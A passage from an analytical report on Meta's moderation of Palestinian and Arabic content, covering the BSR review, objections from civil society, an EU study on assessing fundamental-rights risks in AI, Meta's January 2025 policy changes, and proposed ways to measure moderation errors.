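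By 2025, Meta had stopped work on this recommendation, citing limited resources and broader policy changes that took precedence. The decision leaves harm to the people whom posts attack much harder to detect than harm to the people who write them. Meta can count the notice and any appeal that follow a wrongful removal, but a missed attack on a group may leave no record, especially if nobody in the group sees the post. BSR could describe the harm to Jewish communities abroad, but an auditor today would have no figure from Meta to show whether it had grown.

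### What civil society groups said

Dozens of groups, including 7amleh, Access Now, EFF and Human Rights Watch, welcomed the review in a joint statement and praised BSR for consulting the people affected. But they had two main objections.

The groups first objected to BSR's finding that Meta's bias was unintentional. BSR had found no evidence that Meta set out to treat any group worse, but it had found policies and practices that affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. The groups answered that they had been warning Meta about this for years, so its failure to act had made the bias intentional. Part of the dispute is about the word "intentional", which BSR used to mean deliberate unequal treatment. Meta could have known about the harm without wanting it. But the groups are right that the warnings matter, because a company that knows about a harm has less excuse for letting it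 continue.

They also thought BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. According to the statement, Israel's cyber unit sends Meta tens of thousands of takedown requests a year, and Meta has historically complied with about 90 per cent of them. That rate alone does not show whether Meta removed posts it should have kept or yielded to political pressure, because the unit might mostly report posts that clearly break the rules. Having people check a sample of the posts without knowing who reported them would help settle this, but Meta has not even published the number of requests, a figure BSR had asked for.

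The groups wanted Meta to design the changes with civil society and to publish a detailed timetable. They also asked it to build a lexicon of Hebrew hate speech, citing 7amleh's finding that violent speech was 15 times as common from 6 to 21 May 2021 as in the same period a year earlier.

### Do assessments change decisions elsewhere?

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with developers and users of AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and with experts in those fields. None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks. No developer or user in education mentioned the right to education, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption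 of innocence.

One organisation in the study, which used AI in employment, had checked for bias by gender and age. The check made people more aware of the issue but did not lead to any new measures or policies.

A case involving software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects resembles the dialect problem at Meta. The developer saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later accepted that the results might influence decisions. An expert explained that officials will presume an applicant is lying if the software fails to recognise their dialect. Misreading a dialect on Facebook might lead to the removal of a post, but here it could contribute to sending someone back to a country where they are in danger.

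The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the EU's duty to assess fundamental rights applied to anyone. Since hardly anyone had carried out a proper assessment, the study cannot show how often such assessments change decisions. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Meta's experience with BSR fits this conclusion fairly well, because although BSR was an outside reviewer, Meta chose which recommendations to accept and then judged its own progress.

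### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced changes to its moderation that probably affected more people than all of BSR's recommendations combined. It relaxed its rules on hateful conduct to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. It focused its automated detection on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and decided to wait for user reports before acting on less severe ones. It also raised the confidence threshold for removing posts automatically and stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States.

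In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing these changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not telling the public what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done beforehand. The Board asked Meta to assess the effects on LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, and to report on its progress every six months. It also asked whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis.

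Meta answered in June 2025 on its page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), which it updates as the case proceeds. It said it had assessed the risks before January and had taken account of safeguards, including its other policies and user reports. It did not publish the assessment, and it promised only to consider whether the Board's request was feasible. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still considering this.

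User reports are a weak safeguard for some of the people at risk. If everyone in a private group hates migrants, nobody in it is likely to report a post attacking migrants, and migrants may never see the post. In May 2021, Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, so it depended more on people to find it and missed more of it. That is a reason to worry about the January changes, which have made Meta somewhat more dependent on people to find less severe violations in every language.

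The changes could also help Palestinians. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) presents them as a response to the risk that its moderation restricts free expression, and BSR found that it had restricted Palestinians' expression. Requiring more confidence before a removal should reduce wrongful removals in every language, and may do more for Arabic speakers than some of BSR's recommendations. However, Meta still relies on automated detection in some areas, including terrorism, and many of the errors that BSR found in Arabic concerned the rules on terrorist groups, so Palestinians may benefit less than other users.

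Nobody outside Meta can say which of these effects is larger. Meta has stopped working on the measure that could show whether attacks on a particular group have increased since January. In its 2025 report, it still takes its list of main risks from a 2022 assessment, done before it changed these rules and began to hand much of its moderation to large language models. Meta may well have done a careful assessment in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the plans without seeing it.

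### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out whom its moderation harms, Meta could have people who speak the relevant dialects check random samples of posts that it removed and posts that it left up. The sample of posts left up would have to be large. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten violations, but could easily contain five or eighteen by chance. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100, which is enough for a useful estimate. Checking 100,000 posts in each language, Arabic and Hebrew, would take 20 people about a month at a minute per post. Reviewers could also note whom each hateful post attacked, which would provide most of the information BSR wanted on protected characteristics.

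The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish its own accuracy checks on hate speech in a form that people can compare across languages. Meta says it has launched the first version of a new system to measure the precision of its enforcement, and will share data with the Board as the system matures. Such data would help show how many removals are mistakes in each language, but not how many attacks Meta misses.

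A trial would show whether the new dialect system works. Meta could send a random half of its Palestinian Arabic cases to reviewers matched by dialect and assign the other half as the old system would have. A separate panel of Palestinian Arabic speakers could then check 1,000 decisions from each half without knowing which system was used. If the error rate was, for example, 12 per cent under the old system and 6 per cent under the new one, the new system would have halved it. If the rates were about the same, Meta should look for another cause of the errors, such as the wording of its rules.

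To prove that the review caused the improvement, an outsider would also need Meta's plans from before September 2021, to see which changes it already intended to make and when. It would help to know whether Meta made similar improvements for languages that no such review had covered. If content reviewers in those languages began receiving posts in the right dialect at about the same time, Meta would probably have made the change in Arabic without BSR.
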